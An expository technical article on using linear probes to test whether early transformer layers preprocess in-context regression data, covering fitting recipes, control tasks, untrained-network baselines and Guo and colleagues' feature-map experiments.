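# Linear probing of early transformer layers as a test for preprocessing

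## Hidden states, linear probes and in-context regression

Linear probing is a way to find out what information a neural network holds partway through a computation. A researcher records the network's internal vectors at some layer, fits a linear model to them, and measures how well that model predicts a chosen quantity. Researchers have probed the early layers of transformers, the networks behind today's large language models, to test whether these layers put the data in a prompt into a more useful form that later layers then learn or predict from. Most of the evidence comes from small transformers that solve regression problems, because for these problems researchers can specify in advance what the improved data should be.

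### One prompt in a small transformer

A transformer works on a sequence of vectors, one for each token. A token is a word or part of a word in a language model, and a short list of numbers in a regression problem. The regression prompt consists of n context examples, (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), and a query x. Each input xᵢ is a vector of d numbers (its features), each label yᵢ is a single number, and the model must predict the query's label. *How Transformers Utilize Multi-Head Attention in In-Context Learning?* (Chen, Zhao and Zou, 2024) stacks each input on its label to make one token, and puts a zero where the query's label would go.

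For example, with d = 2 and n = 2, the tokens could be (1, 1, 3), (1, −1, 3) and (2, 5, 0). The labels in the first two tokens equal three times the first feature, so a model that has inferred this rule should predict 6 for the third.

The transformer begins by multiplying each token by a learned matrix. The result is the token's initial hidden state, h⁽⁰⁾, which is usually much longer than the token itself. It has 256 numbers in the model of Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, which has twelve layers and eight attention heads per layer. Every layer then updates each token's hidden state by addition. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the rule, leaving out some normalisation steps, as

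h⁽ˡ⁾ = h⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ˡ⁾ + f⁽ˡ⁾,

where a⁽ˡ⁾ is the output of the layer's attention heads at that token and f⁽ˡ⁾ the output of its feed-forward part.

Attention heads move information between tokens. For each receiving token, a head compares a "query" vector (unrelated to the query at the end of the prompt) with a "key" vector from every token it can draw on. Each comparison gives a weight, and the weighted sum of the tokens' "value" vectors goes into the receiving token's hidden state. Queries, keys and values are linear functions of hidden states. In the standard model, a softmax makes the weights positive and makes them sum to one. Theorists often drop the softmax and use the raw products of queries and keys, which gives "linear attention". In GPT-type models, a head can draw only on the receiving token and earlier ones.

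The feed-forward part, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each position independently, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes. It multiplies the vector at each position by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function such as replacing negative numbers with zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. After the last layer, another learned matrix turns the query token's hidden state into a single number, the prediction.

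The hidden state is thus a running sum. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call it the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They point out that information stays in it unless a later layer removes it, and that each layer reads from it through a linear projection. This is much of the reason for using linear probes. If a linear model can extract a quantity from the hidden state, the next layer could also extract it in one step, though the probe doesn't show whether it does.

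### In-context regression

In-context learning means learning a task from the examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. Garg and colleagues introduced the version that most probing studies build on. For each training prompt they draw a new weight vector w at random, draw random inputs, and compute the labels from them. With noise, which later studies often add, the rule is

yᵢ = ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ + εᵢ,

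where ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and sums the results, and εᵢ is random noise with variance σ². Training adjusts the transformer's own parameters to reduce its squared prediction error over a great many such prompts, and then the parameters stay fixed.

In-context regression involves two easily confused sets of weights. The transformer's parameters are the same for every prompt, while the task's weight vector w is new each time. Memorising any particular w is therefore of no use, and the model has to work out w, or something that serves as well, from the examples in the prompt. It behaves like any learning algorithm, taking in a training set and producing predictions. Conversely, *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) observes that one can view ordinary least squares as an in-context learner.

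To say how good a predictor is, one needs a measure of error on new data. For a task with true weights w*, the population risk of a candidate weight vector w is

L(w) = E[(⟨w, x⟩ − y)²],

the expected squared error on a fresh input and label from that task. Its excess risk is

ℰ(w) = L(w) − min L,

the part of the error that a better choice of weights could remove. When the noise is independent of the inputs, the minimum is σ², at w = w*, and the excess risk works out to E[⟨w − w*, x⟩²]. A transformer outputs a prediction ŷ and no explicit weight vector, so Chen and colleagues define its excess risk as E[(ŷ − y)²] − σ². With a limited number of noisy examples even the best possible learner stays above zero on this scale, since the examples leave some doubt about w*.

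### Least squares, ridge regression and gradient descent

Papers in this literature repeatedly use three standard methods, both as benchmarks for the transformer's predictions and as hypotheses about what its later layers compute. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the context inputs, and y the vector of their labels.

Ordinary least squares picks the weights with the smallest total squared error on the examples:

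ŵ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy.

In the prompt above, this gives ŵ = (3, 0) and therefore the correct answer, 6. When there are fewer examples than features, the inverse does not exist and many weight vectors fit perfectly. The usual choice is the shortest one. No estimator does better than least squares in the noiseless task of Garg and colleagues.

Ridge regression adds a penalty λ‖w‖² on large weights:

ŵ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy.

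With λ = 1, the same prompt yields ŵ = (2, 0) and an answer of 4. This is too low because the penalty shrinks the weights even though the example has no noise. Shrinkage helps when the labels are noisy. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues explain in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022) that if the entries of w are Gaussian with mean zero and variance τ², and the noise is also Gaussian, ridge regression with λ = σ²/τ² has the lowest expected error of any predictor.

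Gradient descent approaches the least-squares solution by small corrections. It starts from some w, usually zero, and repeats

w ← w − (η/n) Σᵢ (⟨w, xᵢ⟩ − yᵢ) xᵢ,

where η is the step size. With η = 0.5, the weights in the small prompt go from (0, 0) to (1.5, 0) to (2.25, 0), and the answers from 0 to 3 to 4.5, on the way to 6.

*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) connects this last method to attention. After one step from w = 0, the prediction for the query is (η/n) Σᵢ yᵢ⟨xᵢ, x⟩. A linear attention head computes exactly this sum if its keys are the inputs xᵢ, its values are the labels yᵢ (times η/n), and the receiving token supplies x. In the example the sum is 0.25 × (3 × 7 + 3 × (−3)) = 3, as before. The transformer's parameters stay fixed, but the same head changes the data in the hidden states by subtracting from each context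 label the part that the step has accounted for, so both labels drop from 3 to 1.5. A second layer of the same kind then adds 1.5 to the prediction, making it 4.5. In the actual construction the predictions build up with a minus sign, which the output matrix reverses.

This kind of construction proves that suitable parameters exist, but not that training finds them, and competing constructions exist. Akyürek and colleagues construct transformers for gradient descent and for ridge regression, taking in one example at a time, while *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) gives a construction that computes the least-squares formula directly for a simple regression task. Good predictions alone are often consistent with several of these accounts, so researchers examine the model's hidden states.

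### The linear probe

A linear probe is a linear model that a researcher fits to a trained network's hidden states, with the network frozen. To probe for a quantity z after layer l, one collects hidden states h⁽ˡ⁾ from many prompts, finds the matrix A and vector b that make Ah⁽ˡ⁾ + b as close as possible to z, and measures the error on held-out prompts. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the term for image classifiers and compared probes to thermometers because they take readings at many places without changing the network. They also explained that layers can put information about the input into a form that a linear model can use but can't add to it, so anything a probe finds after layer 5 was already in the prompt. A single token's hidden state can still gain information, because attention brings it in from other tokens.

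### What counts as preprocessing

The question is whether, after some early layer, the hidden states hold a transformed dataset (x̃₁, y₁), …, (x̃ₙ, yₙ) and a query transformed in the same way, and whether the later layers make their prediction by learning from that dataset instead of the original one. Chen and colleagues conjecture that this happens for one kind of problem, and call it "preprocess-then-optimize". Probing can provide evidence that the transformed data is present, but it cannot by itself establish whether the later layers use it.

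"Transformed" covers at least three different operations, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

**Applying a fixed feature map.** Many relations that are not linear in x become linear after a suitable transformation. If x is a single number, for example, a cubic curve is a linear function of the features (1, x, x², x³). In *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2023) use tasks of this kind, with yᵢ = ⟨w, Φ(xᵢ)⟩ plus noise, where w is new in each prompt and Φ is the same in all of them. The best strategy is to compute every Φ(xᵢ) and run ridge regression on these features. Since Φ never changes, the transformer can store it in its parameters during training, and applying it to an input requires no labels or other examples. An MLP is the natural place to compute Φ, and von Oswald and colleagues describe a transformer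 block in which an MLP transforms the tokens before attention takes its gradient step. Attention can also compute features. In *Understanding In-Context Learning for Nonlinear Regression with Transformers*, Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2026) construct early blocks that use attention to build polynomial features exactly, followed by a final linear attention layer that approximates least squares on them.

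**Putting each input and its label in the same token.** The gradient-descent head described above takes its key xᵢ and its value yᵢ from one hidden state. This works for prompts in the format of Chen and colleagues, who pair the two before the model sees them. Guo and colleagues give each input and each label its own token, so an early head has to copy xᵢ, or Φ(xᵢ), into the token that holds yᵢ. Extra entries in each token encode its position so that the head can find the right neighbour, and von Oswald and colleagues prove that a single head is enough. In plain sequence prediction, where there are no labels and each observation is the target for the one before it, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, expect early layers to bind consecutive observations together in a similar way. This copying creates no new features, but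 later layers may be unable to learn without it.

**Reweighting features with the prompt's own labels.** Suppose that only a few entries of w differ from zero, so that most features are irrelevant, but which ones matter changes from prompt to prompt. Chen and colleagues propose that a layer could estimate each feature's relevance from its correlation with the labels,

r̂ⱼ = (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢⱼ yᵢ,

and multiply feature j by r̂ⱼ in every example and in the query. In the small prompt r̂ = (3, 0), so the query (2, 5) becomes (6, 0) and the irrelevant 5 disappears. With real noise and few examples the estimates are rough, and irrelevant features shrink without vanishing. von Oswald and colleagues describe a relative of this operation that uses the prompt's inputs and ignores its labels: it multiplies each input by I − γXᵀX, where γ is a small constant, which damps the directions in which the inputs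 vary most and lets gradient descent converge faster.

Label-based reweighting is hard to classify as preprocessing. Comparing the two formulas shows that the numbers r̂ⱼ are, up to the step size, the weights that gradient descent reaches after one step from zero. A layer that computes them has already begun to learn the task, so the distinction between preparing the data and learning from it is partly a matter of description. A fixed feature map avoids this problem because it does not depend on the labels.

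### Why researchers use synthetic tasks

For ordinary text, nobody can specify the ideal intermediate quantity for a probe to target. In a synthetic task, the researcher chooses Φ, w and the noise level, and so can compute what each token's hidden state should hold: Φ(xᵢ) at the token for xᵢ, a copy of xᵢ at the token for yᵢ, or the products r̂ⱼxⱼ at the query. In the tasks described, none of these is a linear function of the raw token, provided Φ is nonlinear. So if a probe fails on the raw tokens but succeeds a layer or two later, it has detected computation done by the network.

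Regression has other advantages. Akyürek and colleagues call it "an ideal test-bed" because several algorithms solve it, all of which statisticians understand well, and *Context Collapse* (2026) uses it as a "controlled and analytically tractable setting". There is often a formula for the lowest attainable error, so researchers can tell whether a model performs well enough for its internals to be worth explaining. New prompts are easy to generate, so neither the model nor the probe needs to be given the same task twice.

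A probe for Φ(x) tests only for the representation that the researcher thought of. A model could instead compute MΦ(x), for some invertible matrix M, and make the same least-squares predictions. A linear probe could still recover Φ(x), because undoing M is a linear operation, but it may miss a model that predicts well through a nonlinear recoding or a different method. The tasks are also very different from language. Guo and colleagues concede that linear functions of the raw input may fail to capture realistic settings, where prior knowledge helps with learning, and they added the fixed map Φ to give the transformer some prior knowledge to use.

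## How a linear probe is trained on an early layer, and what its score depends on

A low probing error at an early layer may mean that the layer has learned to compute the target, that the target was easy to begin with, or that any network of the same width, even an untrained one, would have done as well. The right interpretation depends on details of the fitting procedure that papers often leave to an appendix.

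### The fitting recipe

Guo and colleagues set out their procedure in full. Their transformer is the same size as that of Garg and colleagues, with hidden states of 256 numbers. Each prompt contains 41 inputs and 41 labels, in separate tokens. The inputs have 20 entries, and so, in the base setting, does the output of the fixed feature map Φ. The steps are:

1. Generate 2,560 new prompts, run the frozen model on them, and store every token's hidden state after every layer.
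2. Choose a target that the researcher can compute at each position i from the examples up to that point, such as Φ(xᵢ).
3. Set 256 prompts aside. On the other 2,304, use ordinary least squares to fit a matrix that turns the input tokens' hidden states at one layer into the target. Fit a separate matrix for the label tokens, and new matrices for every layer.
4. Apply the matrices to the held-out prompts and average the squared error over prompts and positions.
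5. Divide by the average squared size of the target's entries, so that a perfect probe scores 0 and a probe that always outputs zero scores 1.
6. Do all of this three times, average the results, and plot the error against depth.

When the target is a category instead of a number, logistic regression replaces least squares. The probe computes a score for each category, a softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the fit makes the correct categories as probable as possible. Both fitting problems are convex, an advantage Alain and Bengio point to, so the search for the best weights cannot get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum. A difference in score between two layers therefore comes from their hidden states and not from luck in fitting the probe.

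One matrix serves all 41 positions, so the fit has 2,304 × 41 = 94,464 rows of data. Each entry of the target needs 256 weights, which leaves about 369 rows per weight. This ratio matters because least squares finds some pattern in its fitting data even when the target is unrelated to the hidden states. In that case, a fit with p weights and n rows accounts for about p/n of the target's variance, which is 0.3% here. It would be 11% with 2,304 rows from a single position, and 85% with only 300 rows. Testing on held-out prompts reveals this overfitting, since weights fitted to noise do not work on new data, but a probe fitted to too few rows will also miss information that is present. For image models whose first layers have a few million features, Alain and Bengio suggest fitting the probe to a random subset of those features.

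Rows from the same prompt share a weight vector w and much of their context, so the 94,464 rows are not independent. Guo and colleagues therefore hold out whole prompts, because a random split of the rows could have put the same w in both the fitting and test sets. *Inside the Loop* (2026), which probes small transformers that trace paths through a permutation, takes the same precaution. It fits on 4,000 prompts and tests on 1,000, and no permutation appears in both sets.

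Guo and colleagues use the raw input xᵢ instead of the hidden state for "layer 0" of the plot. The error at this point measures how well a linear function of the input can predict the target. They also use xᵢ for the label tokens, which makes the baseline generous for those tokens, because a label token holds only yᵢ until attention adds information from other tokens.

### Why the error changes with depth

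Alain and Bengio probed for the classes that their image models were trained to predict. In ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, a probe on the input misclassified 99% of validation images. The error then fell at almost every block, reaching 31% after the last one. Layers cannot add information about the image, so the error must have fallen because they changed the form of the information already there. Alain and Bengio attribute this change to the classifier's last step, which is linear. Training therefore directly favors final features that are linearly separable, and separability at earlier layers is a by-product.

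A probe for an intermediate quantity may behave differently. Nothing in training pushes the last layer of a regression transformer to keep Φ(x) readable, and the model can overwrite those features once it has made its prediction. So if early layers preprocess the data, the probe's error for Φ(x) should fall with depth and then perhaps rise again, as it does in the models of Guo and colleagues.

### Why probes are linear, and what they miss

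A probe powerful enough to compute the target by itself reveals little about the network. In the experiments of Guo and colleagues, Φ is a small MLP applied to the raw input. Given enough data, an MLP probe could learn to compute Φ(x) from xᵢ alone, so its error would be low at every layer, including layer 0. *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) reports this problem in forecasting models, where an MLP probe reached its best score at the embedding, before the first layer.

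The other reason is that later layers also read the hidden state through linear maps. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) prove in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that if such a map reads out a feature, the relevant part of the hidden state must lie in a subspace that stays the same in every context. This explains why linear probes so often succeed, but it does not show that every feature a transformer computes has this form, because the theorem assumes a linear readout.

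In their own experiment, they trained a two-layer transformer, with an MLP in place of its final linear map, to divide numbers modulo 97. The model reached about 95% accuracy on validation data, but a linear probe on the same hidden states reached only about 20%. With some other random seeds, the model arranged the numbers in a circle and the linear probe succeeded as well. The hidden states of an early layer can also be decoded nonlinearly, by the MLP in the next layer. A high linear probing error at an early layer is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing.

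*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects other cases of nonlinear coding, such as language models that place the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a spiral. It also describes how much a probe's accuracy can depend on how its target is defined. When researchers probed a transformer trained on records of the board game Othello for whether each disc was black or white, accuracy was 62–75%. It rose to 99% when they probed for whether the disc belonged to the player about to move. The players take turns, so converting one labelling into the other means flipping every label on every second move, which a linear function cannot do. A regression model could cause the same problem by multiplying Φ(x) by a number that changes from prompt to prompt. All the features would be present, but a single linear map could not recover them at the right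 scale.

Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linear representation is well defined only if it specifies the model, location, feature, dataset and tolerance for error. They treat whether the model uses the representation as a separate claim.

### Targets that overlap with the input

Early layers are close to the input, so a probe there can often succeed by using the input itself. Many nonlinear features can be partly predicted by a linear function of the input. For example, suppose x is a standard Gaussian number and the target is max(x, 0), which is x when x is positive and zero otherwise. On the scale of Guo and colleagues, always guessing the target's mean gives an error of 0.68, the best multiple of x gives 0.50, and the best multiple of x plus a constant gives 0.18. A probe on the raw input can thus remove more than four fifths of the error of always guessing zero, without any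 nonlinear computation.

The constant makes a large difference in this example. Guo and colleagues build Φ from nearly the same function, and the formula they print for their probe has no constant term. If their code follows the formula, the raw-input baseline cannot fit the target's mean, whereas a probe on a later layer can if some entry of the hidden state is constant. Part of the drop in error after layer 0 could then be unrelated to Φ. Fitting a constant at every layer rules this out. So does reporting R², the share of the target's variance around its mean that the probe accounts for, provided the baseline also has a constant.

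The cubic features mentioned earlier overlap in the same way. For Gaussian x, a linear function of x accounts for 60% of the variance of x³. To test whether a layer computes the cube, a researcher can instead probe for x³ − 3x, which is uncorrelated with x. More generally, one can find the best linear prediction of any target from the raw input, subtract it from the target, and probe for what is left.

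Targets can also overlap. Given many examples and little noise, ridge regression and least squares make almost the same predictions. A probe that decodes one set of predictions will also decode the other, so its score cannot show which algorithm the model runs.

### Pooling over positions

Fitting one matrix for all positions requires less data and tests whether the model stores the target in the same way throughout the prompt. But if the target varies with position, a probe can raise its score by decoding where in the prompt a hidden state comes from. This isn't a problem for Φ(xᵢ), because the inputs have the same distribution at every position. The norm of the estimated weight vector, however, tends to grow as examples accumulate, so a probe for that norm could score fairly well by decoding only the position.

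*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses this risk in probes that separate successful from failed states in language models. One control gives every state at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which preserves the success rate there but breaks the link to individual questions. All 50 probes at the layers examined scored better than this second control. The average margin was 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

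*Refit the Probe* (2026) creates a similar control by moving whole sequences of labels from one prompt to another. On one task, tracking nested brackets, the control probes scored about 24%, which is achievable from position alone, while the real probes scored 100%. For regression, the simplest precaution is to plot the held-out error at each position. A pooled average can also hide a failure at the start of the prompt, where the model has seen few examples.

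### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can achieve by memorising. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model with recurrent layers, for part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe labels each word as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other types. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so "dog" had the same tag wherever it occurred. No grammatical rule predicts these tags, so a probe can succeed only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

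| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The four probes score almost the same on the real task, but the large MLP could have reached its score mostly by memorising. Even the linear probe memorised a lot. Restricting it to ten linear combinations of the hidden state barely lowered its accuracy, which suggests that the full-size version had more capacity than it needed. Dropout, then the most popular way to constrain probes, did not help the large MLP. But linear probes are not always sufficient. On a harder task, finding the word on which each word grammatically depends, MLPs were more accurate even after tuning for selectivity, so some of that information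 was probably encoded nonlinearly.

In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), a control task overturned a probing result. A nonlinear probe on a Llama model ranked the correct colour of an object among its top ten answers in 82.4% of cases, but the control probe reached 88.2%. There were only about eight colours, so a probe could do well just by learning which labels occur.

Hewitt and Liang also found a problem with comparing layers by accuracy alone. The linear probe scored slightly higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was less selective there (26.0 against 31.4). They attribute this to the first layer being closer to the input, which makes it easier to identify the word, and the word is a strong clue to its part of speech. The higher accuracy therefore does not show that the first layer represents parts of speech better, and the same problem applies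 to any comparison between an early and a late layer.

Researchers disagree about what control tasks measure. Control accuracy evidently reflects how easy the trained model makes it to identify words, as well as the probe's capacity. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) reset GPT-2's parameters to random values and found that a linear probe's accuracy on random tags fell from 48.75% to 35.76%, and an MLP probe's from 69.58% to 45.71%. These results count against Hewitt and Liang's claim that only the probe itself can learn the random tags, which implies that control accuracy should not depend on the network.

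The same paper shows that the choice of control can reverse a conclusion. Li and colleagues proposed extracting parts of speech with a learned prompt instead of a separate probe. Their method relied more on its own learning than the linear or MLP probe when measured by selectivity, but the least of the three when compared with an untrained GPT-2, because on that model it barely beat always choosing the most common tag. Their objection is right about the strict interpretation of control tasks, but selectivity can still be used to compare different probes on the same hidden states, as in the table. A difference in selectivity between layers or models may only mean that one representation makes the input easier to identify.

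Control tasks need a different design in regression, because inputs drawn from a continuous distribution never repeat and so give a probe no word-like items to memorise. Many studies shuffle the targets instead. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026), for example, reports each probe's error as a percentage of the error of a control trained on shuffled targets. Shuffling can reveal leaks between fitting and test data, but it gives little information about the probe's capacity. With four randomly assigned classes, *Tokenization and Architecture* found that control accuracy stayed at about 25% at every layer. As a result, selectivity rose by almost the same amount as raw accuracy between two stages of the model (26.70 and 26.71 points) and added no information.

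Subtracting the control's score from the real probe's score can mislead. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), the control's R² was negative for some tasks because the test items had never appeared in the fitting data, so selectivity was higher than the real probe's score. Reporting the two scores separately avoids this.

A closer counterpart to the random tags would be a second feature map, Φ′, drawn in the same way as Φ but never used in training the transformer. If a linear probe can decode Φ′(x) from a layer's hidden states as well as it decodes Φ(x), the layer has a rich set of general-purpose features, and the low error for Φ is not evidence that the layer learned Φ in particular.

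### How much is decodable from an untrained network

The raw-input baseline cannot rule out this last possibility, because raw inputs have not passed through any nonlinear function. Layers with random weights can make a target easier to decode without any training. Alain and Bengio noticed this in a small network for recognising handwritten digits. Before the network was trained, a probe's error was 8% on the raw image and 2% on the features from the random layers.

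Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) explain why in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* With enough random nonlinear features, some linear combination of them approximates almost any smooth function of the input. In a simulation, they encoded two hidden numbers as 256 random cosine waves and fed these to an untrained network. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered the two numbers almost perfectly, as well as it did from a trained network. The number of features needed depends on the problem, and a problem with 20 inputs needs many more than one with two. Still, Guo and colleagues' hidden states have 256 entries, and a 20-dimensional input has only 231 constant, linear and quadratic terms. A linear probe could plausibly recover much of a mildly nonlinear Φ from an untrained layer of that width.

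A badly chosen regularization penalty for an untrained baseline can exaggerate the effect of training. Kutluozen and colleagues rendered scenes of people and animals and probed DINOv3, an image transformer, for their positions. The average R² was 0.88 for the trained model. For the untrained one it was 0.41 on people and 0.17 on animals, so training clearly mattered. But these figures come from ridge regression with a fixed penalty, which lowers the untrained network's score more because its features vary less. When they chose the penalty by cross-validation, the untrained network reached 0.66.

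*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) probed a four-layer transformer that designs molecules, testing for properties such as size and drug-likeness. The untrained network scored within 0.036 of the trained one on every property, with 0.581 against the trained network's 0.586 for drug-likeness. Only the trained network could produce useful molecules, so training had changed the model, but these probes did not detect the change.

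*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison into a statistical test. One fits the same probe to B copies of the network with random parameters, counts the copies that score at least as well as the trained network, and computes

p = (1 + count) / (B + 1).

The paper compared BERT, an early language model, with 100 random copies in this way. Probes that predicted whether a film review was positive did better than guessing at every layer, but no layer did significantly better than the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the copies. The other layers may still contain the information. The paper notes that much of it is already available in the token embeddings, which is a reason to run the raw-input baseline too.

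Similar accuracy on a trained and an untrained network also does not show that the two probes work the same way. Hewitt and Liang ran ELMo's word vectors through an untrained recurrent network, and a probe on the output labelled parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, close to the 96.6% for ELMo's second layer. Selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for ELMo's second layer, which suggests that the probe on the untrained network relied more on recognising individual words.

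Kutluozen and colleagues reverse the probe and measure how much of the variance in the hidden states a linear function of the target explains. In their simulation, it explained about 20% for a wide untrained network and 99% for a network of the same width trained with a penalty on large weights, although ordinary probes decoded the target almost perfectly from both. If an early layer replaced x with Φ(x), a linear function of Φ(x) should explain a large share of the variance in its hidden states. A low share would suggest that Φ(x) is only one of many functions a probe could read from the layer, although a layer that stored Φ(x) on a small scale would also give a low share.

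Random features are less of a risk when the probe tests for copying. An untrained attention head spreads its weight roughly evenly over the earlier tokens, and a linear probe can recover only about 1/i of the variance of xᵢ from an average of i independent inputs. Accurate decoding of xᵢ at a label token well into the prompt is therefore hard to explain unless the transformer has been trained.

### Minimum controls for a claim about an early layer

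*Inside the Loop* already combines several precautions: it probes every layer, splits the data by prompt, and compares the results with shuffled labels and an untrained model. For the claim that training has led an early layer of a regression transformer to compute Φ(x), a reasonable minimum would be:

- Hold out whole prompts, fit a constant term at every layer, and show the error by position as well as on average.
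- Fit the same probe to the raw input, and check that the later layer still does better on the part of Φ(x) that is not linear in x.
- Fit it to untrained copies of the same architecture at the same layer, choosing any penalty separately for each. At least 19 copies are necessary for p to reach 0.05, which is cheap because none of them needs training.
- Probe for a second map Φ′ that the model never met in training, and report that error next to the error for Φ.
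- Repeat the comparison on several independently trained models, since the test against random copies concerns only the one trained network.

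## Testing whether lower layers compute a known feature map

Guo and colleagues ran the most thorough test of whether early layers apply a fixed feature map. They chose a regression problem whose best solution has two stages, trained transformers until they solved it almost perfectly, then checked whether the two stages occur in different layers.

### The task and the trained models

The labels are yᵢ = ⟨w, Φ(xᵢ)⟩ plus Gaussian noise of variance σ², with a new w in every prompt. The 20 entries of each input and the D entries of w are independent standard Gaussians. The feature map Φ is a random MLP with L layers, drawn once per experiment. Each layer multiplies by a matrix and applies a leaky ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 0.01. Guo and colleagues use random orthogonal matrices and scale the final output to length 1. They vary L from 1 to 4,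 set D to 5, 20 or 80, and set σ to 0, 0.1 or 0.5. The base setting is L = 2, D = 20 and σ = 0.1.

The optimal predictor here is ridge regression on the pairs (Φ(xᵢ), yᵢ) with λ = σ². The baseline of always predicting zero has a risk of 1 + σ², which is 1.01 in the base setting.

The 12-layer transformers were trained for 300,000 steps, with 64 new prompts at each step, to predict every label in a prompt from the examples before it. These roughly 19 million prompts were the models' only source of information about Φ, and none contained a value of Φ. The trained models matched the optimal ridge predictor in all these settings.

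### A transformer that computes features and then regresses

Guo and colleagues first prove that a transformer can carry out the ideal strategy. For any L-layer Φ of this kind, they construct parameters for a transformer with five heads per layer and hidden states of 2D + 30 numbers (for inputs of length 20). It works as follows:

1. Layers 1 to L + 1 compute Φ(xᵢ) at each input token. The feed-forward parts carry out the layers of Φ one at a time. Between them, attention heads that draw only on the token itself move the result into place and delete the old values.
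2. A single head in layer L + 2 copies Φ(xᵢ) into the label token that follows. From the position numbers it computes the weight max(0, 1 − (k − j − 1)²) for receiving token k and source token j, which is 1 when j is the token just before k and 0 for every other token.
3. The remaining layers run ridge regression by gradient descent, one step per layer. They do this for all positions at once, and each input token uses only the examples before it. A last layer multiplies the resulting weights by Φ(xᵢ) to give the prediction.

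The construction replaces the usual softmax with a ReLU divided by the position number, and it uses many more layers than the trained models have. For features of length 1, the proof allows for about 3(1 + 1/λ) log(B/ε) gradient steps, where B bounds the length of the ridge weights and ε is the permitted prediction error. With B = 4.5 (typical for 20 weights) and ε = 0.1, this comes to about 1,150 layers for σ = 0.1 and 57 for σ = 0.5. This many layers is sufficient but not necessary, so the success of a 12-layer model doesn't contradict the proof. But the theorem only gives an arrangement to look for, and doesn't explain how the trained upper layers regress so well in so few steps.

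### Where the features and the prediction appear

Guo and colleagues fitted probes at every layer for Φ(xᵢ) at the input tokens, Φ(xᵢ) at the label tokens, and the optimal ridge prediction at the input tokens.

The probe errors for Φ(xᵢ) at the input and label tokens both fell through the lower layers and rose through the upper ones, while the error for the ridge prediction fell throughout. For Φ with one, two, three and four layers, Φ(xᵢ) appeared at the input tokens after layers 1, 3, 4 and 5 respectively; the construction needs 2, 3, 4 and 5 layers. At the label tokens, Φ(xᵢ) appeared only after layers 5 and 6 and was less accurate, so copying seems to lose some information. The separation was clearest in a model trained with a four-layer Φ, where the features were present at the input tokens after layer 5 and at the label tokens after layer 6, and the ridge prediction improved from layer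 7 onward. Guo and colleagues describe the separation as strong only in certain runs.

In the lower layers, the probe's error was much the same for the first four examples in the prompt as for the rest. This fits a fixed feature map, since a transformation that depended on the labels would do poorly at the start of the prompt. In the upper layers, the error rose more for the first four examples than for the later ones.

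### Why the timing says more than a single score

A low error at one layer would be weak evidence, because much of Φ(x) is easy to predict. Random networks of this kind map different inputs to similar outputs, and more so as they get deeper. For a wide, two-layer Φ, the best linear function of the raw input has an error of about 0.7 without a constant term and about 0.2 with one. With four layers, the errors are about 0.85 and 0.2. The probe's formula, as printed, has no constant term, which could account for much of the drop in error after layer 0.

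But the two-stage account predicts three results that the constant does not explain. The first is that the lowest error moves to a later layer when Φ gets deeper. The architecture, inputs and probe are the same for every Φ, so any benefit from them should appear at the same layer. The other two are that the features reach the label tokens after the input tokens, and that they become harder to decode just as the prediction improves.

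Probing the network at several points in training partly makes up for the lack of a comparison with untrained networks. In a run with L = 2 and D = 10, the probes could not recover Φ after 2,000 steps. After 5,000 steps the lower and upper layers had begun to differ, and the shape of the curves then stayed the same up to 10,000 steps. The architecture was the same throughout, so its nonlinear layers alone cannot explain the drop in error. However, deeper random layers may also make deeper targets easier to decode, which could explain some of the shift with L.

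The probe for the ridge prediction is bound to succeed at the last layer, whatever method the model uses. The model is close to optimal, so its output is close to the ridge prediction, and that output is a linear function of the last hidden state. The probe's useful result is the layer at which its predictions start to improve.

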